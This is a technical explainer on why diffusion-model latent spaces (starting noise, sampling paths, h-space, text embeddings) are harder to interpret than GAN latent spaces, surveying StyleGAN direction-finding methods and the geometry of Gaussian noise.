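# Why Diffusion Model Latent Spaces Are Harder to Interpret Than GAN Latent Spaces

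## What is a latent space, and what counts as one in a diffusion model?

A latent space is a space of internal codes from which a generative model produces its outputs. A generative model is a program that learns from examples, such as photographs of faces, and then makes new items of the same kind. Each code is a list of numbers that marks a point in a space with one dimension per number. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators until about 2020, have a latent space that is easy to identify. Diffusion models, which replaced them, have several spaces that could count as the latent space. Some researchers think these are harder to interpret than a GAN's, and attribute the difficulty to the many steps in which a diffusion model builds an image.

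*The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (Schaerf, 2025) defines a latent space, in the strict sense, as the representation at a network's bottleneck, the layer that compresses the data most. The standard example is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. If its narrowest layer has three neurons, its latent space has three dimensions. In the loose sense, the term covers the activations of any layer, meaning the numbers the layer computes for a particular input.

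A direction is a vector added to a code or activation to change the output. A concept is a property of the output that a person can name, such as age, pose or "contains a dog". Schaerf (2024), in *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space*, uses the colour blue to show how the two connect. A researcher generates many images, labels each by its main colour, and fits a boundary in the latent space between the codes of blue images and the rest. The vector perpendicular to this boundary is a direction for blue, and adding it to any code should make the picture bluer. If nothing else in the picture changes, the direction is well disentangled. Researchers often use "interpreting a latent space" to mean finding directions like this one.

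### The GAN generator

Two networks make up a GAN, and they train against each other. The generator turns a random code into an image, while the discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones. Once training ends, only the generator matters, and it amounts to one function:

x = G(z)

A GAN turns a code z, usually about 512 numbers drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, into an image x. *Unifying Diffusion Models' Latent Space, with Applications to CycleDiffusion and Guidance* (Wu and De la Torre, 2022) describes GANs as deterministic maps, meaning that the same z always gives the same x. Some GANs also add a little random detail. StyleGAN, the family best known for meaningful directions, first converts z into a second code in a learned space called W, then generates the image from that code.

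A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels holds 196,608 numbers, three for each pixel, so the generator expands its 512-number code 384-fold in a single pass. Apart from the random detail, any difference between two of its images must come from a difference between their codes.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program takes a clean image x_0 and mixes it with n, an array of the same size filled with independent Gaussian random numbers:

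x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · n

The timestep t sets how noisy the mixture is. The quantity α_t falls on a fixed schedule from 1 at t = 0 (the clean image) to almost 0 at t = T (nearly pure noise). When α_t is 0.25, for instance, the image is multiplied by 0.5 and the noise by about 0.87. This notation follows *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020). *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), which made the method competitive, uses ᾱ_t for the same quantity and sets T to 1000.

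The denoiser is a neural network that takes x_t and t and outputs ε_t, a prediction of n. Training repeatedly picks a random image, timestep and noise sample, mixes the image and noise according to the timestep, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error between ε_t and n. Ho and colleagues used one set of weights for all timesteps, so only the input and the resulting activations differ from step to step.

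A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the image. Solving the noising formula for x_0, with ε_t in place of n, gives the predicted clean image:

P_t = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_t) / √α_t

To generate something new, a sampler starts from pure noise x_T and works down to x_0. The sampler of Song and colleagues, DDIM, computes each new state from the last one like this:

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · P_t + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε_t

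The first term is the predicted clean image, scaled. The second, often written D_t, is the "direction pointing to x_t". The update has the same form as the noising formula, with estimates in place of the true image and the true noise. Each step subtracts all the noise that the denoiser has estimated, adds back a slightly smaller amount of the same noise, and passes the result to the denoiser again.

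DDIM is a deterministic sampler. Once x_T is fixed, so is the image, a property that *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) counts among its main advantages. The older DDPM sampler of Ho and colleagues is stochastic and adds a term:

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · P_t + √(1 − α_{t−1} − σ_t²) · ε_t + σ_t · r_t

Here r_t is a fresh array of Gaussian noise at every step, and σ_t sets its strength. The squares of the two noise coefficients still add up to 1 − α_{t−1}, so the total amount of noise is the same as before. DDPM merely swaps part of the old noise for new. Setting σ_t to zero recovers DDIM, while the DDPM value is

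σ_t = √((1 − α_{t−1}) / (1 − α_t)) · √(1 − α_t / α_{t−1})

Both samplers run on the same trained network, but they differ in how much the starting noise, x_T, determines the image. Song and colleagues found that with DDIM, the same x_T gives images with mostly the same high-level features whether the sampler takes 20 steps or 1000. With DDPM, the same x_T leads to widely different images. Running the network repeatedly is also slow. On one graphics card, generating 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels took about 20 hours with DDPM and less than a minute with a GAN.

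### Inside the denoiser

Ho and colleagues chose a U-Net for their denoiser. The first half, the encoder, shrinks the array's height and width in stages while increasing the number of channels, the values stored at each location. The second half, the decoder, expands the array back to full size. The bottleneck lies between them. Skip connections carry activations from the encoder straight to the decoder, so information can reach the output without passing through the bottleneck.

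Researchers call the activations at the U-Net's bottleneck h-space. The U-Net produces one set of these activations per timestep. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, each set is an 8 by 8 grid with 1280 channels, or 81,920 numbers. The bottleneck is smaller than the U-Net's input only in height and width. The input is a 64 by 64 grid with 4 channels, or 16,384 numbers, so the bottleneck holds five times as many.

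Newer systems have mostly dropped the U-Net. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) replaced it with a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. This diffusion transformer cuts the array into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector (a token), and passes the tokens through a stack of layers. The largest version has 28 layers and 1152 numbers per token. With 2 by 2 patches, a 32 by 32 by 4 array becomes 256 tokens, or 294,912 numbers at every layer. Because all the layers have the same width, there is no bottleneck to study.

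*Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) reports that this architecture has already displaced the U-Net in advanced diffusion models, and the survey *Generative Models* (2026) describes it as a dominant family. Findings about h-space therefore do not automatically carry over to current image generators.

Most people steer these models with text. A separate network, the text encoder, converts the prompt into a series of vectors, roughly one per word or word fragment. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues fed these vectors into the U-Net through cross-attention (*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, 2021). In cross-attention, every location in the image array takes in a weighted mix of the text vectors. Some diffusion transformers instead process image and text tokens in a joint attention step, with separate weights for each type of token.

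The same paper by Rombach and colleagues gave "latent diffusion" its name, but it used "latent" in a different sense. To save computation, they first trained an autoencoder to compress images, then ran the diffusion process on the compressed arrays. In the version that Peebles and Xie used, a 256 by 256 colour image becomes a 32 by 32 by 4 array, which has 4,096 numbers instead of 196,608. After the last denoising step, a decoder turns the array into pixels in one pass. *Generative Models* reports that nearly all large image and video generators now work this way.

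The compressed array is still laid out like a picture. Rombach and colleagues wanted a space "perceptually equivalent" to pixels, with only imperceptible detail removed, and left the diffusion model to learn the content. Schaerf likens decoding to opening a JPEG file. The autoencoder shrinks the arrays the diffusion model works on, including the starting noise, but this compression gives no particular reason to expect a direction in the space that corresponds to "smile".

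### Four candidates

No single object in a diffusion model does everything that z does in a GAN. Four do part of the job.

| Candidate | Size | Does it fix the image? |
|---|---|---|
| GAN code z, for comparison | about 512 numbers | Yes, apart from any added random detail |
| Starting noise x_T | 196,608 numbers for a 256 by 256 colour image | With DDIM, for a given prompt; not with DDPM |
| Whole path: x_T plus every added noise | 196,608 × 1,001, or about 197 million numbers, for 1000 steps | Yes, for a given prompt |
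| Denoiser's activations | 81,920 numbers per step at Stable Diffusion's bottleneck | Not the bottleneck alone |
| Text embedding | one vector per word or word fragment | No; the noise matters too |

In the 2025 essay, Schaerf proposes four properties that people expect of a latent space, which are also useful tests. The space should be dense, so that any point drawn from its distribution gives a sensible image, and smooth, so that neighbouring points give similar images. It should also be organised, with distances that match the similarities people see, and relevant, so that changes in the code visibly change the output.

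The starting noise, x_T, is the closest formal match to z. It is Gaussian, the user draws it once, and under DDIM it determines the result. DDIM can also run approximately in reverse, from an image to the noise that would regenerate it. This is called inversion. When Song and colleagues inverted and regenerated small test photographs, the average squared error per number, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.014 with 10 steps each way and 0.0001 with 1000. So x_T can serve as a code for an existing image, but it doesn't compress anything, since it has as many numbers as the array it generates.

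Opinions differ on how orderly this space is. Schaerf describes it as dense but only partly smooth, with images that soon jump to something quite different as the noise changes, and finds no organisation in it. Song and colleagues moved gradually from one x_T to another under DDIM and obtained meaningful blends of the two images. Both judgements are based largely on looking at sample images. They also concern different kinds of model. Schaerf's examples come from text-to-image systems, where the prompt already supplies much of the content and the noise mainly affects composition, whereas Song and colleagues had no prompt to hold the content fixed.

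With a stochastic sampler, x_T alone does not determine the image, so the code must also include the rest of the sampling path. Ho and colleagues call all the states x_1 to x_T latents, each as large as the data. Wu and De la Torre object that the distribution of these half-denoised images depends on the training data, unlike the simple Gaussian behind a GAN. They instead define the code as x_T together with every noise array the sampler adds. This makes even DDPM a deterministic map x = G(z), although z is far longer.

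They also show how to compute such a code for an existing image. They add noise to the image to get a full series of states, then solve for the r_t that takes the sampler from each state to the next. Feeding the resulting code back into the sampler reproduces the image exactly. DDIM adds no noise during sampling, so this candidate latent space reduces to x_T.

*Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) treats x_t, an intermediate state along the path, as the latent space and edits images by shifting x_t at chosen timesteps. x_t is the same size as the image array, and the user must decide when to make the edit, which a GAN user never has to do.

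The third candidate is h-space, the activations at the denoiser's bottleneck. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) proposed it in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, and recent editing methods such as *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still build on it. H-space determines only part of the image, because skip connections carry other information around the bottleneck. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) swapped the bottleneck activations of two samples at every timestep and kept all the noise the same. High-level traits such as gender moved between the images, but the backgrounds did not.

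Schaerf's 2025 essay describes a broader version of that exchange. The experimenter generates two images in parallel and, at every timestep, inserts one image's activations at a single layer into the generation of the other, then repeats this for each layer. Some layers controlled the structure of the picture, others its content, and others its colours and surface detail. The most important layers were late in the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, around the bottleneck and early decoder in Stable Diffusion XL, and entirely in the decoder in Kandinsky. Schaerf found no layer that determined the whole image. Diffusion transformers showed a similar split between layers, which suggests that the U-Net's shape is not the only cause.

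Text embeddings are the candidate latent space that ordinary users work with. They are strongly relevant to the output, and Schaerf also rates them fairly dense and smooth. They are organised more by language than by appearance. For example, given the embedding halfway between those for a dog and for someone riding a horse, the model generated the interior of a room. However, text embeddings belong to the text encoder rather than the diffusion model itself, and many diffusion models have no text encoder. They also don't fully determine the image, because the same prompt produces a different image with each new starting noise.

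### Tools for finding directions

One way to find a direction is to use labelled examples, as with blue. Two other methods need no labels. The first, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the perpendicular directions along which a large set of codes varies most. A person then moves a code along each direction to see what changes in the image.

The other method starts from a single image and uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in each input number changes each output number. Its leading right singular vectors are the perpendicular input directions in which a small step of fixed size changes the output most. Neither method guarantees that a person will recognise a concept in the result, since both select directions with large effects, and a large effect may mix several concepts.

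For a GAN that maps 512 numbers to a 256 by 256 colour image, the Jacobian has about 100 million entries. For a diffusion model that maps starting noise to an image of the same size, it has nearly 39 billion. Haas and colleagues, who work with the Jacobian from the bottleneck to the predicted noise, avoid writing out the full matrix. They use power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the matrix and its transpose until the strongest direction stands out. They have to do this separately at each timestep because the Jacobian changes as the noise level falls.

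### The claim that iteration makes the space harder to interpret

In *LatentGandr*, which presents a visual tool for exploring latent spaces, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the latent spaces of diffusion models as "generally less interpretable than those in GANs". They attribute this to the fact that a GAN makes an image directly from a structured vector, while a diffusion model progressively denoises random noise. As a result, they argue, diffusion models lack clearly defined semantic axes, which are directions that match concepts such as age or expression. They grant that latent diffusion has helped by working in a compressed space, but consider its directions still less well aligned with meaning than a GAN's.

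This passage comes from the paper's review of earlier work. The paper's experiments compare the new tool with other ways of exploring a latent space, but none compares how easy GANs and diffusion models are to interpret. The claim fairly reports a common view, but it needs evidence from elsewhere.

Schaerf stated the argument about steps more precisely in 2024. A GAN's space is "univocal", meaning that for a chosen layer, one code determines one image. A diffusion model works iteratively, so "there is a latent space for every timestep". The essay also cites a comparison by Schaerf, Alfarano and Postma of how the two kinds of model represent colours, which found that colours that look alike to people had similar representations in StyleGAN but not in the diffusion models. Schaerf describes this line of research as very preliminary.

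Besides the number of steps, Schaerf offers the bottleneck's size and spatial layout as reasons for the result. The bottleneck has 81,920 numbers, 160 times as many as the usual GAN code, so images are probably scattered thinly through the space. Each of its 64 locations mostly describes one part of the picture, whereas a GAN's vector applies to the whole image. Neither property depends on running the network many times. A single-step network could have a large, spatial code, and a diffusion model could take a compact vector as an extra input at every step.

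## Why do directions in GAN latent spaces carry meaning?

Ordinary GAN training uses no labels for age, pose or smiling, and the discriminator only classifies images as real or generated. Yet researchers have found latent directions that change all three attributes in the images a trained generator produces. Most of the evidence comes from work on StyleGAN between 2018 and 2020, which set the standard of comparison for diffusion models.

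### From Z to W

In older GANs, the random code z enters the generator only at the first layer. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) adds a mapping network in front of the generator. This network has eight layers and turns each z in a space Z into a code w in a space W. Both z and w consist of 512 numbers.

The rest of the generator, called the synthesis network, has 18 layers, and w goes to all of them. At each layer, a learned matrix and offset convert w into a "style", which is a scale and a shift for every channel. The layer first normalises each channel to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then applies the scale and shift. Since the next layer normalises again, each style controls only one layer's processing. Separate noise inputs supply random detail, such as the exact placement of hairs.

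Karras and colleagues argue that W can be less entangled than Z because it need not follow a fixed distribution. Suppose the training photographs show women with long and short hair, but men only with short hair. Codes in Z come from a fixed Gaussian, and the generator has to turn every part of it into a plausible face, which leaves no region for long-haired men. The mapping from Z to facial features therefore has to curve, and a straight step towards longer hair may also make the face more feminine. The mapping network learns how densely codes fill each region of W, so it can leave the region for long-haired men empty and keep the directions for hair length and masculinity straight.

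The argument shows only that W *can* be less entangled. Karras and colleagues also conjecture that training tends to make it so, because realistic images should be easier to generate from a disentangled code. They devised two measurements to check this.

### Path length and separability

Perceptual path length measures how abruptly the image changes as the code moves steadily from one point to another. For Z, the definition is

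L_Z = average of d(G(z(u)), G(z(u + δ))) / δ²

Here z(u) is the point a fraction u of the way along an arc between two random codes, and δ is 0.0001. The function d compares two images using the activations of an image-recognition network, weighted to match human judgements of similarity. For small changes, d grows with the square of the change, so the formula divides by δ². For W, the path is a straight line between two values of w. The average covers 100,000 samples, and a low value means the image changes smoothly along the path.

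A line between two points in W may cross regions that the mapping network never produces. Karras and colleagues therefore report path length both along the full path and only at its ends.

Linear separability measures how well a flat boundary divides the codes by attribute. Classifiers label 200,000 generated faces for 40 attributes, and the less confidently labeled half is discarded for each attribute. A linear classifier then predicts each label from the code alone. The score is exp(Σ H(Y|X)), where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the true label Y that remains once the linear prediction X is known. Perfect prediction of every attribute would give a score of 1.

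| Generator and space | Path length, full | Path length, ends | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, no mapping network: Z | 412.0 | 415.3 | 10.78 |
| Traditional with mapping network: Z | 896.2 | 902.0 | 170.29 |
| Traditional with mapping network: W | 324.5 | 212.2 | 6.52 |
| Style-based, no mapping network: Z | 283.5 | 285.5 | 9.88 |
| Style-based with mapping network (StyleGAN): W | 234.0 | 195.9 | 3.79 |

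In the traditional generator with a mapping network, W separates attributes far better than Z. This is expected, because the synthesis layers receive only w. A fairer comparison is between W and the Z of a generator without a mapping network, where the synthesis layers receive z directly. W still separates attributes better, scoring 6.52 against 10.78 in the traditional design and 3.79 against 9.88 in the style-based one (lower is better). This fits the argument about fixed distributions, although the eight trained layers that the mapping network adds may also contribute to the improvement.

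StyleGAN's short paths are due in large part to its noise inputs. A style-based generator without them had a full path length of 446.2 in W, worse than the traditional generator's 412.0 in Z. Adding the noise inputs cut the path length to 200.5 but barely changed separability, from 3.61 to 3.54.

### InterFaceGAN: directions from labels

A boundary that sorts codes correctly is useful for editing only if crossing it changes the image as expected. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, tested this with a method called InterFaceGAN. It has four steps:

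1. Generate 500,000 faces from random codes, and score each one for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses with a separately trained network.
2. For each attribute, take the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. Fit a linear classifier to the codes of 70% of them.
3. Take the vector v of length 1 perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, and edit a face by changing its code to z + a·v, where a sets the strength.
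4. If direction v₁ also changes an unwanted attribute with direction v₂, use v₁ − (v₁·v₂)v₂ instead. This removes the part of v₁ that points along v₂.

They first applied it to Progressive GAN, a traditional generator trained on photographs of celebrities. The boundaries correctly classified 95.6% to 100% of the held-out 30% of high- and low-scoring faces. On the other 480,000 faces, many of them ambiguous, accuracy ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose. The 80.1% for eyeglasses is not very informative, because glasses are rare in these images and a classifier that always predicted "no glasses" might do as well.

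Moving codes along the directions changed the faces. The pose direction turned heads gradually, even to angles scarce in the training data. The researchers also labelled 4,000 flawed images by hand and found a "quality" direction that repaired some of the flaws.

The fourth step works in Z because the codes are Gaussian. If two attribute scores rise linearly along v₁ and v₂, their correlation equals v₁·v₂, the cosine of the angle between the directions. The measured values roughly agree. For gender and eyeglasses, the cosine was 0.52 and the correlation across generated faces was 0.47. For age and gender, they were 0.49 and 0.42. Perpendicular directions should therefore give independent attributes, and the correction let the researchers add glasses without making the person older or more masculine.

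In StyleGAN's W, the attribute directions were already almost perpendicular, and edits over long distances changed other features less than in Z. But ageing a face still tended to add glasses, and subtracting the overlap between the two directions didn't help because they barely overlapped. W does not follow a Gaussian distribution, so perpendicular directions no longer guarantee that the attributes are independent.

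### GANSpace and SeFa: directions without labels

InterFaceGAN can only find attributes for which someone has a classifier. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) instead found directions with PCA and named them afterwards. They converted many random z vectors to w, ran PCA on the results, and gave the user a slider for each direction.

GANSpace found that the first 20 or so PCA directions accounted for all the large changes of viewpoint and layout in every model it examined. In StyleGAN2, the first 100 were enough to describe an image's overall appearance, and the other 412 made subtle changes. In a test on pictures of cats, fixing the first eight PCA coordinates and randomising the other 504 preserved a cat's pose but changed its appearance, whereas fixing the coordinates along eight random directions preserved almost nothing.

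Some PCA directions still mixed concepts. The second direction for faces changed both head rotation and gender. Applying it only to the first three layers rotated the head with much less change in gender.

*Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (Shen and Zhou, 2020) introduced SeFa, a method that finds directions without generating samples. It uses only the weights of the generator's first operation on the latent code z, which has the form y = Az + b. Moving z by a·v changes y by a·Av, whatever z was. SeFa chooses the unit vectors v that maximize ‖Av‖², which are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues. For StyleGAN, A stacks the matrices that convert the code into styles at the chosen layers. The calculation takes less than a second.

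SeFa's directions are also the leading right singular vectors of A, which is the Jacobian of that first operation. The operation is linear apart from a constant, so its Jacobian is the same for every image and one calculation gives directions for the whole space. The Jacobian of a diffusion model's denoiser, by contrast, changes with the timestep.

*OptGAN* (2022) points out that SeFa is approximately PCA on the weights, while GANSpace is PCA on the codes. Shen and Zhou asked people which method changed a chosen attribute more adequately, and the participants picked SeFa 59% of the time and GANSpace 41%. However, SeFa failed to find a direction for eyeglasses. Glasses alter a small part of the picture, and the method favours directions with large effects. The best candidate direction raised the classifier's score for glasses by 0.09 and its score for masculinity by 0.55.

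### StyleSpace: single channels

*StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) examines the style numbers that the generator computes from w. A StyleGAN2 model for images of 1024 by 1024 pixels has 9,088 of these numbers, of which 6,048 control the internal feature maps and 3,040 control the conversion to colour.

"StyleSpace Analysis: Disentangled Controls for StyleGAN Image Generation" compared Z, W and StyleSpace on 31 facial attributes, using scores from 0 to 1. The disentanglement score, which is high when each coordinate captures at most one attribute, was 0.31 for Z, 0.54 for W and 0.75 for StyleSpace. The completeness score, which is high when each attribute depends on at most one coordinate, was 0.21 for Z, 0.57 for W and 0.87 for StyleSpace. Both scores evaluate individual coordinates, so a space with good directions that run diagonally across its coordinates would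 score poorly.

Wu and colleagues find the channel for an attribute by taking example images that show it and measuring how much each channel's value differs from its average over all generated images. They rank channels by the mean of this difference divided by its spread, so a high-ranking channel differs both strongly and consistently. With 1,000 examples per attribute, they found at least one controlling channel for 16 of 26 attributes. Gender, black hair and grey hair each had exactly one. The other ten attributes, including "young" and "chubby", had no clean single channel. Often 10 to 30 examples were enough, compared with the 20,000 that InterFaceGAN starts from.

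They also compared the three methods on gender, grey hair and lipstick, adjusting each edit so that the target attribute changed by the same amount. StyleSpace edits disturbed other attributes least. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) used the same ranking to look for channels that open a macaque's mouth or close its eyes.

### What makes these methods work

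None of the four methods changes the generator, and people named the directions only after training. Training a GAN to have meaningful directions does not necessarily work better than finding them afterwards. Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with a version of Progressive GAN whose training encouraged separate, informative factors. In their examples, turning the head in that model also changed the hair colour, while SeFa's pose direction on the ordinary model did not. The model's design still matters, as the mapping network shows. StyleGAN2 also includes a training penalty that, as Li and colleagues note, makes movement through the latent space smoother.

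All four methods rely on each image having a single code. A label for an image therefore also applies to its code, so researchers can use a standard classifier to find the boundary. The methods also rely on generation in one pass, so no later step can undo an edit.

Low dimension also helps, though its effect is easy to overstate. PCA on 512 numbers takes little compute, and a person can look through the first 20 directions in an afternoon. But StyleSpace has almost 18 times as many numbers as W and scores better. It still seems to benefit from low dimension because every ordinary StyleSpace code comes from a w of 512 numbers, so the codes fill only a 512-dimensional slice of the larger space.

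Sending the same code to every layer makes directions easier to refine. The layers work at increasing resolutions, so restricting an edit to some of them restricts the kind of change. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), the longer version of the 2019 work, measured this in StyleGAN. Moving w along the pose direction at all 18 layers raised the pose score by 0.51, and moving it at only the first two raised the score by 0.42. Most of the gender effect came from the next two layers, and the last ten had almost no effect on any of the five attributes. *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering* (2026) found a similar hierarchy in a StyleGAN that makes non-photorealistic images, with information about style, colour and illumination spread unevenly over 16 layers. *InterFaceGAN* also found working directions in Progressive GAN, where the code enters only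 once, so sending it to every layer is not essential.

### Where the directions fail

#### Entanglement from the data

GAN directions reproduce correlations in the training photographs. In the celebrity photographs, older men wear glasses more often than other people. In Progressive GAN, InterFaceGAN's uncorrected eyeglasses direction raised the masculinity score by 0.37 but the glasses score by only 0.24. Härkönen and colleagues found that making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and that rotating a dog often opened its mouth. They could not produce some combinations at all. For example, their wrinkle direction aged adults but had no significant effect on children.

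#### Long distances

A direction works best near the codes it was derived from. In Progressive GAN, once an edit took a code more than about 5 units from the boundary, the face no longer looked like the same person. Fewer than one random code in a million lies that far out, so the generator had almost no training there. Li and colleagues describe a related problem with applying PCA to a whole latent space. If the usable codes lie on a curved surface, a straight global direction can leave that surface and produce less reliable images. They instead compute separate PCA directions for each small neighbourhood, so no single direction applies to every image.

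#### Real photographs

To edit a photograph with a GAN, a user must first find its latent code. This step, called GAN inversion, is hard. One approach adjusts a code repeatedly until the generated image matches the photograph, which took about three minutes per image in Shen and colleagues' 2020 experiments. The other trains an encoder network to predict the code, which took less than a tenth of a second but preserved less of the person's identity. Both approaches worked badly with Progressive GAN, and one reconstruction gave an Asian person Western features.

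More flexible codes are harder to edit well. Wu and colleagues inverted photographs into W, StyleSpace, and W+, an extended space in which each layer has its own w. StyleSpace gave the closest reconstruction and W the worst, but the order reversed after editing, with W giving the most natural images. The extra freedom lets inversion settle on codes unlike any that the mapping network would produce, and directions learned from ordinary codes do not work well on them.

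Researchers have eased the trade-off between accurate inversion and editability but not removed it. *MambaStyle* (2025) still treats it as the central difficulty for encoders, and the survey *Image Inversion* (2025) adds computational efficiency as a third requirement. *GeoNaviDiff* also names inversion and the fixed generator as constraints on using GAN controls with real images. Diffusion models have an advantage here because DDIM inversion with enough steps can reproduce a photograph almost exactly.

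#### Varied images

The best results come from faces that software has cropped and aligned. Härkönen and colleagues found no direction that moved a face sideways in StyleGAN2, because the faces in the training set were all centred. Wu and colleagues found that 30.9% of feature-map channels for faces consistently affect one region of the picture, such as the hair, compared with 15.3% for cars and 7.8% for bedrooms. The comparison is rough, since the models had different resolutions and the face regions came from a different labelling network.

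BigGAN generates a thousand categories of object. Härkönen and colleagues found that its zoom direction worked in every category they tried, but a direction that made images bluer could mean winter in one category and night in another. So a direction's meaning can depend on the image even in a single-pass generator. Many diffusion models train on images at least this varied, and comparing them with a StyleGAN trained on aligned faces exaggerates how much of the difference in interpretability comes from the type of model.

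Some researchers have moved away from GAN directions. Earlier experiments on how people judge images used StyleGAN with GANSpace. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) applies the approach to AI models that process images and text, but uses a diffusion model with added named controls instead. It describes GANSpace's directions as only "sometimes recognizable", with many still entangled, and StyleGAN's images as less realistic and diverse.

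## Why does a direction in the noise rarely match a concept?

With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise x_T determines the image, as z does in a GAN. A researcher could therefore treat x_T as the latent code and search for directions in it using the methods that worked on StyleGAN. Whether those directions would match concepts depends on which region the noise occupies and how the sampler maps that region to images.

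### The Gaussian shell

A vector of D independent Gaussian numbers has an average squared length of D, because each number contributes 1 on average. Its length is therefore close to √D. The spread of the length stays near 0.7 however large D is, so it shrinks relative to the length as D grows. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) gives a mean length of 3.94 for 16 dimensions, with a relative spread of 18%, and 5.61 for 32 dimensions, with a relative spread of 13%. A GAN code of 512 numbers has a length of about 22.6, with a relative spread of 3%. The noise for a 256 by 256 colour image has 196,608 numbers and a length of about 443, with a relative spread of 0.16%. Nearly every array a diffusion model starts from therefore lies in a thin shell at that distance from the origin.

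A straight line between two points on the shell passes through its empty interior. Two random draws in so many dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular, so their midpoint has a length of about √(D/2), or 314. That is more than 180 standard deviations below the shell's radius of 443. At timestep T, the denoiser has practically never received such an input in training.

A similar limit applies to an edit of the form x_T + a·v, where v is a direction of length 1. Random noise has a standard deviation of 1 along any such v, while two random arrays lie about 627 apart. A single direction accounts for one part in 196,608 of the variation in the noise, compared with one part in 512 for a GAN code. A large enough step might have a visible effect, but it moves the array off the shell. Moving 100 units usually lengthens the array from 443 to about 455, an increase of 16 times the usual spread in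 length.

Song and colleagues avoided the hollow interior by moving along an arc, a method called spherical interpolation:

x(u) = [sin((1 − u)θ) · x_a + sin(uθ) · x_b] / sin θ

Here x_a and x_b are two noise arrays, θ is the angle between them, and u runs from 0 to 1. Since θ is close to 90 degrees, each array has a weight of about 0.71 at the halfway point, and the blend has a length of 443 again. With 50 DDIM steps, this blending produced gradual transitions between pairs of faces, bedrooms and churches. Song and colleagues also blended four arrays at a time to fill a grid of images. These paths show that the noise space is fairly smooth, but they don't isolate concepts, since everything that differs between the two images changes at once.

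A noise array can have the right length and still fail to produce a sensible image. In *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) gave two text-to-image models an array with the most likely length but with all its numbers equal, and both models failed. They also point out that the all-zeros array fails, even though it is the most probable array and has a far higher likelihood than any real draw. They attribute these failures to the network learning to rely on many statistical properties of its training noise, of which length is only one.

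They propose a correction called LOL, short for Latent Optimal Linear combinations. Suppose that a user mixes several independent noise arrays x_k with weights w_k. The variance of each number in the mixture is then β = Σ w_k², and dividing the mixture by √β restores it to 1:

z = (Σ w_k · x_k) / √(Σ w_k²)

For the midpoint of two arrays, β is 0.5, and the division increases the length from 314 back to 443. The result has exactly the distribution of fresh noise if the original arrays did.

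To compare methods, Bodin and colleagues took photographs from 50 categories, inverted them with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and interpolated between 1,250 pairs, each from a single category. They used a classifier to check whether the images along each path still showed that category. They also measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for more realistic output.

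| Interpolation method | Category recognised | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.92% | 199 |
| Spherical | 64.6% | 42.6 |
| Norm-aware optimisation (searches for a path of likely lengths) | 62.1% | 46.0 |
| LOL | 67.4% | 38.9 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from no longer using an uncorrected straight line. LOL does only slightly better than spherical interpolation, but it also handles more than two arrays. Bodin and colleagues used the noise behind five images of sports cars to define a five-dimensional subspace of Stable Diffusion 3's noise. Every point they tried in it gave a plausible car, though a prompt also kept the subject fixed throughout. Such a subspace makes the noise space easier to explore, but the subspace's axes come from the five example images, so nothing ties any of them to a single concept such as colour or body shape.

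### Gaussian data: directions as pixel patterns

Keeping the noise on the shell keeps the images realistic, but it leaves open what a direction does to them. For very simple data, the answer has an exact formula. Khrulkov, Ryzhakov and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport*, proved that if the training data follow a Gaussian distribution with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, an ideal deterministic sampler with infinitely many small steps computes

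x_0 = m + Σ^(1/2) · x_T

The covariance matrix measures how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. Its eigenvectors are the principal components that PCA finds, and each has a variance λ. Along each component, the noising formula gives the state x_t a variance of α_t·λ + 1 − α_t. The sampler keeps x_t the same number of standard deviations from the mean at every timestep. The variance is 1 when sampling starts and λ when it ends, so the sampler multiplies that component of the noise by √λ.

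Suppose an image has two neighbouring pixels, each with a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The principal components are "both pixels brighter", with a variance of 1.9, and "one brighter, the other darker", with a variance of 0.1. The sampler multiplies noise along the first by 1.38 and along the second by 0.32, so the direction that brightens both pixels has the largest effect on the image. In larger photographs, the leading components are mostly broad patterns of light and dark, such as overall brightness or a gradient from top to bottom.

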